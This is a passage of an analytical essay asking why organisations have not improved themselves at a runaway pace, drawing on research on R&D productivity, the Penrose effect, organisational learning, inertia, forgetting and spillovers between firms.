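Engelbart's laboratory lost its funding before anyone could see how much its methods would improve it, and a lack of resources may have held back other organisations too. Alex Mennen suggested something similar in the discussion under Benthall's post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, writing that a corporate singularity seemed extremely difficult to bring about "with the resources available to corporations today".

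Mennen didn't say which resources. The word could mean at least five things, and we would expect to see something different in each case.

| Scarce resource | What we should see if it is the main obstacle |
| --- | --- |
| Money | The richest organisations improve fastest |
| Skilled people | Organisations speed up when they can hire as many experts as they like |
| Managers' attention | Organisations that grow fast in one period slow down in the next |
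| Computing power | Improvement accelerates as computers get cheaper |
| Unexploited ideas | Each further gain takes more research, however rich the organisation is |

### Money

Benthall's post treats money as the way to get everything else, from computing power to AI research.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had some of the steadiest funding of any organisation. AT&T's near-monopoly on telephone service paid for its work from 1925 until the government broke up the company in 1984. The money also attracted skilled people, who invented the transistor in 1947 and began writing the Unix operating system in 1969. Programmers then used Unix to write more software, including later versions of Unix, so Bell Labs had a loop like the one Engelbart wanted, yet it didn't run away. However, a 1956 legal settlement kept AT&T out of most businesses other than telephones,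 so it couldn't exploit everything its researchers found. Bell Labs is therefore good evidence that secure funding isn't enough to make an organisation run away, but weaker evidence about what a rich company could do if it were free to expand.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has had more freedom. According to its annual reports, it spent about $12 billion on research and development in 2015 and $49 billion in 2024. Its revenue grew by about 14% in both years. Revenue per employee rose by 57% between those years, but only by about 19% after inflation. That is 2% a year, roughly what the Horndal ironworks achieved with no new investment. Revenue is an imperfect measure because it misses improvements to products that Google gives away. Even so, a fourfold increase in research spending doesn't seem to have made the company improve any faster.

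Alphabet also had money to spare. In 2024 it spent about $62 billion buying back its own shares, more than it spent on research. Its directors may have misjudged what more research would achieve, but they had the money to pay for it.

If rich organisations were using their wealth to get ever better at inventing, they should also be pulling ahead of everyone else. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) matched 45 years of American patents to the firms that owned them. Firms with more than 10,000 workers produced about 70% of breakthrough patents at both the start and the end of the period, while their share of all patents fell by roughly ten percentage points.

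Money seems to help somewhat. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that among American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, output responded more strongly to research spending in market leaders than in young and small firms. This could be because a leader can apply each improvement to more sales, which would make research more profitable without making the next improvement easier.

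### Managers' attention

A firm with plenty of money still can't hire managers who already know how it works. The economist Edith Penrose built a theory of growth on this point in her 1959 book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. Managers who have worked together for years know each other's strengths and what their firm's people and equipment can do. New managers can learn this only on the job, from the existing ones, who then have less time to plan and run the firm's expansion. If the firm hires faster than its experienced managers can cope with, the expansion will go badly.

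Suppose managers can spare a fifth of their time for training, and each recruit takes up half a manager's working year. Ten managers can then train four recruits a year, so the management team can grow by at most 40% a year. A team growing at that limit still doubles about every two years and is more than 800 times as large after twenty.

On Penrose's argument, therefore, the need to train managers limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can become. Once recruits have learned the job, they can train others. Managers also have spare time after they finish an expansion, and Penrose (1960) argued that unused resources of this kind stimulate further growth. In the growth law, such a firm can reach at most r = 1, which means growing by a constant percentage every year. For that percentage to keep rising, the firm would have to keep finding faster ways to train managers.

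Economists call this limit the Penrose effect. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* sets out a testable prediction, that a firm that has grown quickly should grow more slowly in the next period. A 2011 study of 11,525 Swedish firms by Lockett and colleagues found this pattern. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 144,705 Dutch firms observed between 2011 and 2019. For every extra 10% that a firm grew by hiring in one year, it grew by about 4.4% less in the next. The reduction was about 3% in larger firms and about 5% in smaller ones.

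Part of this slowdown may be a statistical artefact. The calculation compares each year's growth with the same firm's average over only about four years, so one unusually good year raises the average and makes the other years look worse. In the simplest version of such a calculation, four years of purely random growth would produce a slowdown of about 2.5% for every extra 10%. Firms may also hire enough people for two years and then pause, whether or not their managers are overworked. Neither study measured how managers spent their time.

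A firm that is short of managers can also buy another firm, which comes with its own. In Sweden, firms that did this grew faster by hiring the following year. In the Netherlands, they grew slightly more slowly at first, but acquisitions significantly increased growth two to four years later, especially when the two businesses were moderately related. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues think firms first have to absorb the cost of combining the two organisations. So a firm with money can probably get more of managers' attention this way, but only after a delay.

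Self-improvement also takes managers' time, and a shortage of time was one reason the Indian textile plants gave for abandoning the practices they had learned. Such a shortage could slow each round of improvement. But it can't easily explain why century-old companies haven't run away, because they have had time to train many generations of managers.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Perhaps organisations have had enough money and managers, but each new improvement is harder to discover than the last. The best-known evidence for this comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom also worked on the trial in India.) They start from a simple relation:

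growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If a field once needed a hundred researchers to grow at 5% a year and now needs two hundred to grow at the same rate, its research productivity has halved.

Their best-known example is the computer chip. By the 2010s, keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had declined across a range of industries, products and firms. Ando and colleagues summarise the results as a fall of about 5% a year across the American economy and 8 to 10% a year in individual firms. At that rate, a firm has to double its research effort every seven or eight years just to keep growing at the same pace. Alphabet fits this pattern. It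 grew 14% in both 2015 and 2024, but spent about three times as much on research in 2024, after inflation. A 2020 follow-up study, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the method outside the United States and found a decline there too.

The firm-level figures may exaggerate how hard ideas are to find. A company's growth can slow because most of its potential customers already use its product, and this method would count that as a fall in research productivity.

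Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier version of the study, questions why steady exponential growth should be the standard. Suppose a laboratory of fixed size starts with a capacity of 100 and adds 10 every year. Its capacity grows by 10% in the first year but by only 5% in the year after it reaches 200, so its measured research productivity has halved, even though each researcher adds as much as before. This is a fair objection to the word "harder". But it doesn't support the case for a runaway process, which needs percentage growth to rise. A laboratory that adds the same amount every year has an r of 0.

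Another objection, from Fort and colleagues, is that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and much else. Fort and colleagues counted patents instead and found that firms were getting more of them per research dollar than in the 1970s. They also followed individual firms over time and found that a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also tended to increase their sales per worker faster, and this link didn't weaken. The decline was in the growth that firms' own patents and hiring didn't account for, possibly because firms now benefit less from each other's ideas.

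Patents cover only some important ideas, and a modern patent might represent a smaller advance than an old one. But the results were similar when Fort and colleagues counted only breakthroughs or weighted patents by how often other firms cited them. The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. A firm with 100 patents that gains ten a year from a constant budget has a steady yield per dollar, but its stock of patents grows by a smaller percentage each year. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their firm-level estimates concern the number of new patents and don't guarantee that the percentage growth will rise. Even at the improved figure of 39%, a firm that doubles its spending gets much less than twice as many ideas.

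Ando and colleagues doubt that research productivity could have fallen by 8 to 10% a year without managers noticing and cutting their budgets, which instead rose. They estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research has roughly doubled since the 1970s. Firms would normally do more research until the return fell again. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research had fallen, so neither could explain why the return stayed high. They conclude that research now loses its commercial value faster because rivals overtake it sooner. For example, VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. In 1983 Lotus introduced a better spreadsheet, which quickly replaced VisiCalc as the market leader.

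They infer this faster obsolescence partly by ruling out other explanations, though a separate estimate based on rivals' research spending supports the same conclusion. If they are right, a firm can be good at finding ideas and still fail to build up a lead. When a rival overtakes its product, its engineers keep what they have learned, but the firm loses the income that would have paid for the next round of research.

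### Human minds as a fixed input

Several participants in the LessWrong discussion thought the real obstacle was that an organisation can use money to hire more people, but not to make them think faster or change how their brains work. One commenter pointed out that people can't choose to think more slowly in exchange for a larger working memory. A programmer who has learned to guard against a certain security flaw will still sometimes forget to do so, whereas a program can apply the same check every time.

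People also can't copy their skills. Training two people to understand a large program takes about twice as much effort as training one. A company that has trained one excellent engineer and wants a thousand has to find and train the others separately, however much it is willing to pay, and it competes for them with every other company that wants good engineers.

Another commenter argued that the links between people are too slow, estimating that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits of information a second, while the optic nerve carries 10 million. The comparison is misleading because the optic nerve mostly carries raw visual detail that the brain discards, while a written sentence can sum up months of work. A company can also send one memo to ten thousand people at once. But each of them still has to read it, and anyone who needs to understand a colleague's half-finished design can do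 so only as fast as the two can talk.

Organisations can get around the copying problem for routine tasks by giving people procedures to follow. A commenter gave the example of a McDonald's, where the staff probably couldn't work out from scratch how to run the restaurant but can make a decent hamburger by following instructions from headquarters. The second shift at the car plant likewise benefited from procedures that the first shift had developed. It is much harder to write instructions for inventing a better restaurant, and an organisation needs that kind of skill to keep improving itself.

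Benthall again replied that an organisation has computers as well as brains. His example was the pharmacy chain CVS, which records customers' purchases when they swipe their loyalty cards and analyses the data to decide what to stock and how to price it. No individual could do this. He added that employees can change too, through training and communication, and that an AI can't directly rebuild its own hardware either.

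Benthall's opponent answered that such a system is only as good as its algorithms, and that once those approach human level, the result is AI. This seems right, which would make Benthall only partly right. An organisation can escape the limits of human thinking by giving more of the work to machines, as Tim Tyler also argued, but how far it can go depends on what the machines can do. As with Intel's process development, the slow steps limit the overall speed. If people do 40% of the work in each improvement, even infinitely fast computers would make the process at most 2.5 times as fast.

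For the same reason, a shortage of computing power doesn't convincingly explain most of the record. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If computing power had been the main obstacle, organisations should have improved much faster by the end of that period than at the start. Yet growth in American sales per worker has been fairly flat since 1977, according to Fort and colleagues. Computers were plentiful by 2012, when one commenter described clusters with 560,000 processors and databases that could expand almost indefinitely at little extra cost per machine. Such systems do best with work that splits into independent pieces. Until recently, no software could use all those processors to do a researcher's job. AI developers, whose models now do some of that job, have a stronger case for blaming a shortage.

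### A shortage or a ceiling?

If an organisation is short of a resource, getting more of it should help for as long as the supply lasts, whereas an organisation close to a ceiling will only reach it sooner. The difference can be hard to see at first. Suppose two organisations are each on course to gain 5 units of capacity this year, and both double their research effort. The first is simply short of researchers, so its yearly gain rises to 10 units and stays there. The second is 50 units below a ceiling and had been closing a tenth of the gap each year. It now closes a fifth, so it also gains 10 units in the first year, but its gains then shrink as the gap narrows.

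| Years after doubling research | Yearly gain, short of researchers | Yearly gain, near a ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.3 |

After one year the two are identical, so a company's results published then would look like proof that money had been the problem. By the tenth year they clearly differ. But few companies keep their research effort steady for that long, and even a clear fall in the gains might only mean that ideas were getting harder to find, which can happen without any ceiling.

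It also matters how widely we define "resources". If the word includes ideas that nobody has found yet, the explanation is true by definition, because any organisation that has reached its ceiling has run out of those. Mennen's claim is informative only if "resources" means things an organisation could have had more of.

Researchers are the best candidate for the resource in short supply. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. If twice as many researchers work twice as fast, a workforce that stayed at its 1971 size would have managed only about ten doublings by 2014. But if the workforce had doubled every time the number of transistors did, each doubling would have taken 43% less time than the one before, and progress would have run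 away until something else limited it. Ideas in this field were getting harder to find, but slowly enough that a sufficient supply of researchers could have more than made up for it.

To hire on that scale, a chip company would have had to grow its workforce three-million-fold. None could have, because better chips didn't train engineers or bring in enough money to pay for so many. The strongest version of the resource explanation is that the companies had money but couldn't turn each gain in capacity into a proportional gain in research effort, because research depended on people, who are slow to train and impossible to copy.

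It may not hold outside the chip industry. In one of Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the whole American economy, each doubling of productivity requires nearly six times as many researchers to keep growth at the same rate. If so, growth would keep slowing even if the research workforce doubled each time productivity did. But the estimate assumes that slow growth reflects a shortage of ideas, which Fort and colleagues dispute. If they are right, the true figure is lower and adding researchers would help more.

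## Why do improvements inside organisations stall or get lost?

An organisation that could hire all the researchers it wanted would still have to use their discoveries and avoid losing them. Organisation theorists have described many ways this goes wrong. A few set a limit on what the organisation can achieve, but most only slow it down or are tendencies that good managers can resist.

### Learning too quickly

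March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished two ways for an organisation to use its time and money. Exploitation means refining and applying what it already knows, and exploration means looking for something new. A restaurant exploits when it speeds up its most popular dish and explores when it tries an unfamiliar cuisine. Exploitation usually brings results sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that does more of whatever has worked will gradually favour it over exploration. March argued that this tendency makes learning effective in the short run but potentially self-destructive in the long run.

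He illustrated a related problem with a simulated organisation of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 facts. Each statement of fact is either true or false, and each person starts out believing it, disbelieving it or having no opinion, at random. The organisation also has a code, meaning the official beliefs in its rules and procedures, which starts with no opinions at all. Nobody can check the facts directly. In every round, beliefs change in two ways:

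- Where the code contains an opinion that a person doesn't share, the person adopts it with probability p₁.
- The code changes to match the people who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^m, where m is the number who disagree minus the number who don't.

In March's model, p₂ sets how readily the organisation's code, its shared set of beliefs, changes to match the views of better-informed members. If p₂ is 0.5 and five of these members disagree with the code on a belief while two agree, the majority m is 3 and the code switches 87.5% of the time. March optimistically assumed that the organisation can tell who the better-informed people are.

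Eventually everyone held the beliefs in the code, including the false ones, and nothing changed after that. When people adopted those beliefs quickly, the organisation reached this point sooner but with fewer correct beliefs. It ended up with the most correct beliefs when the code changed quickly and the people changed slowly.

An organisation's code, meaning its shared beliefs, can improve only by incorporating the beliefs of people who disagree with it. The code is usually closer to the truth than the average member, so each person gains by adopting it at once. But if everyone does so, the few who were right where the code was wrong will give up their correct beliefs before these can be added to it. A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge and the fast ones got most of the benefit,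 so nobody had a personal reason to be slow.

Replacing some of the staff also helped when people learned quickly. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of their beliefs were both different and correct. Turnover mattered most when the world was changing, which March modelled by giving each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every round. With a fixed staff, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than guesswork, because once everyone agreed, nothing could correct an outdated belief. At that rate of change, a frozen set of beliefs loses half its remaining advantage over guesswork every 17 rounds. Replacing about a tenth of the staff each round prevented this decline.

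An organisation with a fixed staff and no way to test its beliefs cannot improve past this limit. Real organisations can run tests, as Toyota's workers do whenever they change a procedure. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's simulation, found that organisations benefited greatly from letting people experiment freely, though they could overdo it. Managers can therefore offset the tendency to agree too early.

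March also pointed out that learning often makes performance more consistent, which is a disadvantage for an organisation trying to come first among many rivals. An organisation with 100 equally good rivals has a 1% chance of coming first. Suppose it raises its average performance by half a standard deviation, but does so by standardising its work, which makes its results vary 30% less. If performance follows a bell curve, its chance of coming first falls to about 0.6%.

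### Stuck with a good method

Even an organisation that experiments may reject a better method because it hasn't yet learned to use it. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, called this a competency trap. Suppose the surveying firm completes 100 surveys a month with its present software. With a new program it would complete only 70 in the first month, but its output would rise by five each month until it reached 150. The firm would be back at 100 in the seventh month, having completed 105 fewer surveys than it would have with the old software, or about a month's work. If it judges the program by the first month, it will never switch, and as it gets better at using the old software, the new program will look worse by comparison.

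Levitt and March gave the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as examples of competency traps. They added that a trap is unlikely to last if the alternative is much better, and that people who learn new methods quickly are less likely to fall into one. A trap can therefore easily keep an organisation from making a 50% gain, but is less likely to keep it from making a tenfold one. An organisation can also escape the trap by accepting a few months of worse results.

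Escape is harder when several things have to change together. In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, Levinthal (1997) pictured every possible way of organising a firm as a point on a landscape, with better-performing arrangements higher up. If each choice affects performance independently of the others, the landscape has one peak, and a firm can climb it by improving one thing at a time. If the effects of the choices depend on each other, there may be many peaks. The table below gives the yearly profit of a hypothetical furniture maker, in millions of dollars.

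| | Sells through shops | Sells directly to customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard furniture | 6 | 4 |
| Furniture made to order | 3 | 9 |

A firm that sells standard furniture through shops might make a profit of 6 units. Changing only its products or only its sales method would lower that profit, but changing both would raise it to 9. The firm is on a peak, meaning that no single change would improve its results. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) write that local adaptation leads to the closest peak, which may be very far from the best one. Which peak is closest depends on where the firm started, so its form at its founding can affect it permanently.

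There can be many peaks. With ten yes-or-no choices, a firm has 1,024 possible arrangements, and each has ten neighbours that differ from it in one choice. If the choices interact so strongly that a neighbour's performance is effectively random, each arrangement has a 1 in 11 chance of beating all its neighbours, so there are about 93 peaks on average.

A firm that changes one thing at a time gets stuck at a local peak, where no single change would improve it. The firm can also change many things at once, but if it already does better than 99% of possible arrangements, a random jump will improve it only one time in a hundred. Each successful jump halves, on average, the number of better arrangements left to find. Managers can improve these odds by thinking ahead, by copying a competitor that has found a higher peak, or by reorganising the firm so that its parts depend less on each other.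 A new technology can also change the landscape so that a former peak is no longer one.

### The danger of changing

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a different reason why organisations stay as they are. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they argued that customers, investors and employees prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to repeat the same routines. In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) account of the theory, these routines also create strong pressure against change. Flexible organisations fail more often, so the survivors tend to be those that resist change.

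Hannan and Freeman thought it especially dangerous to change an organisation's core, meaning its mission, form of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. They wrote that in a very uncertain world, attempts to adapt are "essentially random with respect to future value". If that were generally true, self-improvement would do more harm than good on average, since even a useless change costs money. The Indian management trial showed that the claim is too strong for changes to ordinary factory work, but it may be closer to the truth for changes of mission or strategy.

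Core changes are dangerous partly because they make other changes necessary. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003), in *Cascading Organizational Change*, give the example of General Motors, which adopted a new decentralised structure in 1920 and then had to alter its product policy, its financial policy and its ways of coordinating the divisions to fit. While people are reorganising, they miss opportunities. The arithmetic is the same as for the multiplication factor, but with losses in place of gains. If each change requires 0.5 further changes on average, one change leads to two in total, including the first. In an organisation whose parts are more closely connected, the average might be 0.9, and the total would be ten.

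Tests of whether change leads to failure have given mixed results. In *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2003) followed American carmakers from 1885 to 1981 and recorded when each one moved the centre of its technological range. Across all firms, they found no significant effect of a move on the risk of failure. But when they allowed the effect to vary with size, a move raised the risk for firms that made between six and roughly a million cars a year. The effect was largest at about 2,600 cars a year, where a move made failure 1.7 times as likely. A wide enough range of products cancelled out the added risk.

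Such a risk adds up for a firm that often changes its core. Suppose a company normally has a 6% chance of failing each year, which gives it a 29% chance of lasting 20 years. If it makes a major change every year, and each one multiplies that year's risk by 1.7, its chance of lasting 20 years falls to 12%.

Dobrev and colleagues also found that each earlier move was associated with a risk of failure about 3% lower, which suggests that firms can learn to survive change. But the pattern may arise because weak firms fail before they have made many moves. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, attributed much of the disagreement between studies to hidden differences like this between firms. For example, suppose a strong firm makes a profit of 10 a year for five years, reorganises, and then makes 9 a year for five more. A weak firm makes 5 a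 year for all ten years and never reorganises. The average profit is 6.7 in the years without an earlier reorganisation and 9 in the years after one, so reorganising appears to raise profit, even though the strong firm made less after it reorganised.

The remedy is to compare each firm with its own past. When Beck and colleagues did this, they got very different results from those of the usual method. This works for profit or growth but not for survival, because a firm can fail only once, so we can't be sure how dangerous major changes are. Even if Hannan and Freeman were right about the danger, it would make improvement slower and riskier but wouldn't limit how far a firm could improve, since a firm that survives a change may be better off in the long run.

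### Forgetting

Organisations can also lose improvements they have already made. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses the labour hours for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Over the first 112 aircraft, the hours per aircraft followed a classic learning curve, falling to about a sixth of the original figure. They then rose to a second peak with the 181st aircraft in March 1980.

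Part of the rise in hours came from a shorter version of the aircraft that Lockheed introduced in 1978, because only some of what its workers had learned carried over. The rest came from forgetting. Production varied between four and 42 aircraft a year, and when a company lays off workers in a bad year, it often can't get the same people back. Union rules made this worse, because experienced workers had first claim on better jobs, so filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. A strike in late 1977 can't explain the rise, because it affected only the beginning. Nor can idle workers kept on the payroll while orders were low, because the hours should then have peaked when production was lowest, and they peaked when production had recovered.

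Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience every month, or 39% a year. Forgetting puts a floor under the costs on a learning curve, because experience stops growing once the company forgets as much each month as it learns:

highest level of experience = monthly output / monthly rate of forgetting

A company that builds two aircraft a month and loses 4% of its accumulated experience each month can never have more than 50 aircraft's worth of experience. On an 80% learning curve, its 250th aircraft will need 68% more labour than if it had lost none. Any fixed rate of production has such a ceiling. The company can raise it by producing faster, keeping its staff or writing more down, but doubling production lowers the eventual labour per aircraft by only 20%.

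It is unclear how much forgetting matters for organisations in general, because estimates range from possibly nothing in the wartime shipyards to several percent a week at the car plant. Aircraft assembly is probably more prone to forgetting than most work, since much of the skill lies in what individual workers know and can do.

### When an improvement programme succeeds

Many companies try to prevent this kind of drift with a permanent improvement programme. Arthur Schneiderman, who ran the one at the American chipmaker Analog Devices, noticed in the 1980s that a well-run project tends to cut the number of defects by half in a fixed period, then by half again in the next, and so on:

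defects after t months = minimum + (starting level − minimum) × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life in months and the minimum is the lowest possible level. The half-lives he collected averaged about 11 months. His rule of thumb was three months for a problem within one department, nine for a problem that crossed departments, and 18 for one that also involved other organisations. By this rule, after 18 months the simplest projects will have removed 98% of the avoidable defects and the hardest only half.

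When a process's defects halve at regular intervals, its improvement follows the equation for a true ceiling, dA/dt = c(L − A). The defects fall exponentially, but a factory in which 90% of products are good can raise its output of good products by at most 11% this way. This ceiling applies only to one process. To go further, the company has to improve something else.

A company can get into trouble when one part of it improves faster than another, as happened at Analog Devices. *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (Sterman, Repenning and Kofman, 1997) describes the quality programme the company started in 1987. By 1990 the company had cut product defects tenfold, halved the time it took to make a chip, and raised the share of usable chips from 26% to 51%. Over the same period its share price fell by about two thirds, and it made the first layoffs in its history.

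Analog could now make about twice as many good chips with the same factories, so it needed to sell far more of them. New products would have helped, but developing a chip involves many departments as well as customers, and that work improved much more slowly than manufacturing, which left the company with idle capacity. Analog also tended to set prices by adding a fixed percentage to direct production costs. When those costs fell, so did prices, and less money was left to pay for research and administration. The company then laid people off, and employees had less reason to suggest improvements that might eliminate their own or their colleagues' jobs.

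The late 1980s and 1990 were also a difficult time for chipmakers, so Sterman and colleagues had to simulate the company to separate the programme's effects from everything else. Their explanation depends on how well that simulation represents Analog. The damage wasn't permanent, and the company's yearly sales rose from just under $500 million in 1990 to about $2.6 billion in 2000.

Other programmes fail earlier because managers cut the time spent on improvement. Repenning and Sterman (2001) called this the capability trap in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. Suppose a maintenance department spends a fifth of its time preventing faults, just enough to keep its capability at 100. Its output is capability multiplied by the share of time left for ordinary work, which gives 80. A manager under pressure then cancels the preventive work.

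| Months after the cut | Capability (falling 5% a month) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the cut | 100 | 80 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 81 | 81 |
| 5 | 77 | 77 |
| 12 | 54 | 54 |

For four months the decision looks like a success. By the time output falls below its old level, the manager may well blame lazy workers and demand more effort, which leaves even less time for prevention. Reversing the decision is also hard, because restoring the preventive work after a year would immediately cut output from 54 to 43. The Indian textile plants that dropped their new practices may have been in a similar trap.

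A department can also use the same loop to improve. Fewer breakdowns mean less time spent on repairs, which leaves more time for preventing breakdowns. Sterman has described how BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, cut its yearly pump failures this way, from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One improvement made the next easier, but the amount of repair time that can be freed is limited. If staff spend half their time on repairs and a tenth on prevention, ending all repairs would let them do six times as much preventive work, but would leave no more repair time to free. The trap is a matter of management, and BP's refinery shows that people can get out of it.

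### How long companies last

An organisation that avoids all these problems still needs time for its gains to add up, and most companies don't stay independent for long. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group disappeared from the records within roughly a decade, whatever their industry, and old companies were about as likely to disappear as young ones.

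A company whose productivity grows 2% a year needs about 116 years to raise it tenfold. With a half-life of ten years, about one company in 3,000 would remain listed that long. Older companies are no less likely to be delisted in a given year than younger ones, which suggests that companies don't steadily get better at dealing with whatever threatens them. But their competitors also improve, so a company could become much more capable in absolute terms without becoming any safer.

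But most of these disappearances weren't failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of them, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. When Daepp and colleagues included the companies that were still listed at the end, they estimated the yearly risk of disappearing at about 6%. Bankruptcy and liquidation together made up about half a percentage point of this. If these were the only ways companies disappeared, their half-life would be about 150 years. That estimate is certainly too long, because some failing companies find a buyer first and others leave the stock market before they close.

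After a merger, the buyer may spread the acquired company's methods through a larger organisation or let them decay, perhaps because it wanted only the customers. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) counts takeovers as deaths but compares some of them to a caterpillar turning into a butterfly. The study looked at 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, in 1984 but not in 2021. They had lasted between 13 and 259 years, and the oldest was a brewery. An improvement of even 2% a year would compound to a 170-fold gain over 259 years. Short lives therefore limit how much improvement most companies can accumulate, but the few that last could accumulate far more.

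### Companies that renewed themselves

Some companies have changed their core and prospered, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of these theories. Intel began as a maker of memory chips. According to Robert Burgelman's *Fading Memories* (1994), its share of the market for its main type of memory chip fell from 83% in 1974 to about 1% in 1984 as competitors caught up. Many managers still thought of Intel as a memory company, but its rule of giving factory space to whichever products earned the most per silicon wafer had gradually moved production towards microprocessors. When Intel's leaders decided in 1985 to abandon that type of memory chip, only one of the company's eight factories was still making it.

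An ordinary routine thus led Intel to do much of the exploring that March thought routines would crowd out. The change was also gradual, so Intel didn't have to adopt a very different strategy all at once. A rule like this can fail elsewhere, because it favours products that are already profitable, and a new technology often isn't.

Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman proposed a more deliberate solution in *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004). A company puts its new business in a separate unit with its own staff and methods, while senior managers run both that unit and the old business. The separation protects the new business from the demands of the old one. They studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. More than 90% of the 15 with this structure reached their goals, while none of those run by cross-functional or unsupported teams did.

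These results are encouraging, but companies weren't assigned these structures at random. Managers who took an innovation seriously enough to give it a separate unit may also have given it more money and better people. We also hear more about companies that renewed themselves than about those that tried the same thing and disappeared. Kodak, for example, built an early digital camera in 1975 and later invested heavily in digital photography, but went bankrupt in 2012.

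Its rival Fujifilm survived the collapse in demand for photographic film by applying its knowledge of chemistry and thin films to flat-screen materials, medicines and cosmetics. But much of what it had learned about making film cheaply was of little use in its new businesses. It had to start again near the top of several new learning curves, where costs are high and the first gains come easily.

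## Did organisations run away together, if not singly?

Fujifilm had to start again in its new businesses, but it could buy computers, chemicals and machine tools from companies that had kept improving. Perhaps it is better to look at the whole population of organisations, which may keep improving even as each one levels off or disappears. Benthall hinted at this when he remarked that one could call the expansion of global capitalism a corporate singularity.

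Tim Tyler developed the idea in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, arguing that Good's intelligence explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify itself, not a machine smarter than any human, and that people and machines together already form such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and programs already do much of the translating, tidying and testing of other programs. He expected machines to take over the rest gradually, one kind of task at a time. The examples show that civilisation contains a loop of improvement, but a loop doesn't have to accelerate, as Hanson said of the word "recursive".

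A participant in the reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used the same larger unit to explain why companies haven't run away. Consulting firms study business methods, yet none has started a chain of ever better firms. If a company were smarter than whatever designed it, it should be able to design a better company, as Good's machine designs a better machine. The participant suggested that the real designer is something larger and smarter than any company, such as the culture or the market. It's true that no company working today invented double-entry bookkeeping or limited liability, and few could manage without them. But a market can't set out to design a better company, so it's unclear what "smarter" means here.

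Organisations as a whole have improved a great deal. According to the Maddison Project, a database of historical economic estimates, world output per person rose about fourteenfold after inflation, from about $1,100 in 1820 to about $15,000 in 2018, though machinery and schooling account for part of the rise. The factories described earlier raised their overall productivity by 17 to 70%. The main difference is how long the improvement lasted, because a fourteenfold rise over 198 years is only 1.3% a year. The Horndal ironworks improved faster than that, and the mattress factory improved at five times that rate.

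World growth once accelerated. Maddison estimates that output per person grew by less than 0.1% a year in the eight centuries before 1820. The growth law produces rising percentage growth when r is above 1, so this acceleration is the closest thing to a runaway process in the economic record. But *Innovation flow through social networks*, which models how improvements spread between firms, cites Maddison's finding that the average growth rate in rich countries has been roughly constant since 1870.

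### Improvements leak

If firms level off on their own but improve together, something must carry improvements from one firm to another. Rivals read each other's patents, take apart each other's products and hire each other's engineers. Economists call the benefit that other firms get from one firm's improvements a spillover.

When a firm does research, others with similar technology can learn from it, and others with similar products may lose customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these two effects in data on American firms. To find out what the research caused, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper whether or not a firm has promising ideas. The learning effect was much larger, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid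 for the research. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of these returns had risen from three to four.

So a firm that makes an improvement gets roughly a quarter to a half of the improvement's value. Some of that may be business taken from rivals, which adds nothing to the total. This makes it harder for one firm to run away, but may help all firms run away together.

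Suppose 21 firms work on similar problems, and each unit of improvement in one firm leads to a further 0.3 units there and 0.05 units in each of the other 20. Inside any one firm k is 0.3, so a firm cut off from the others would soon level off. Across all 21 firms k is 1.3, so each round of improvement is 30% larger than the last. Nobody has measured these numbers for real firms, and they can't be read from the returns to research, because those are measured in money rather than further improvements. If k inside a firm were 0.2 and spillovers multiplied it by four, k for the whole group would be 0.8, and the group would level off too.

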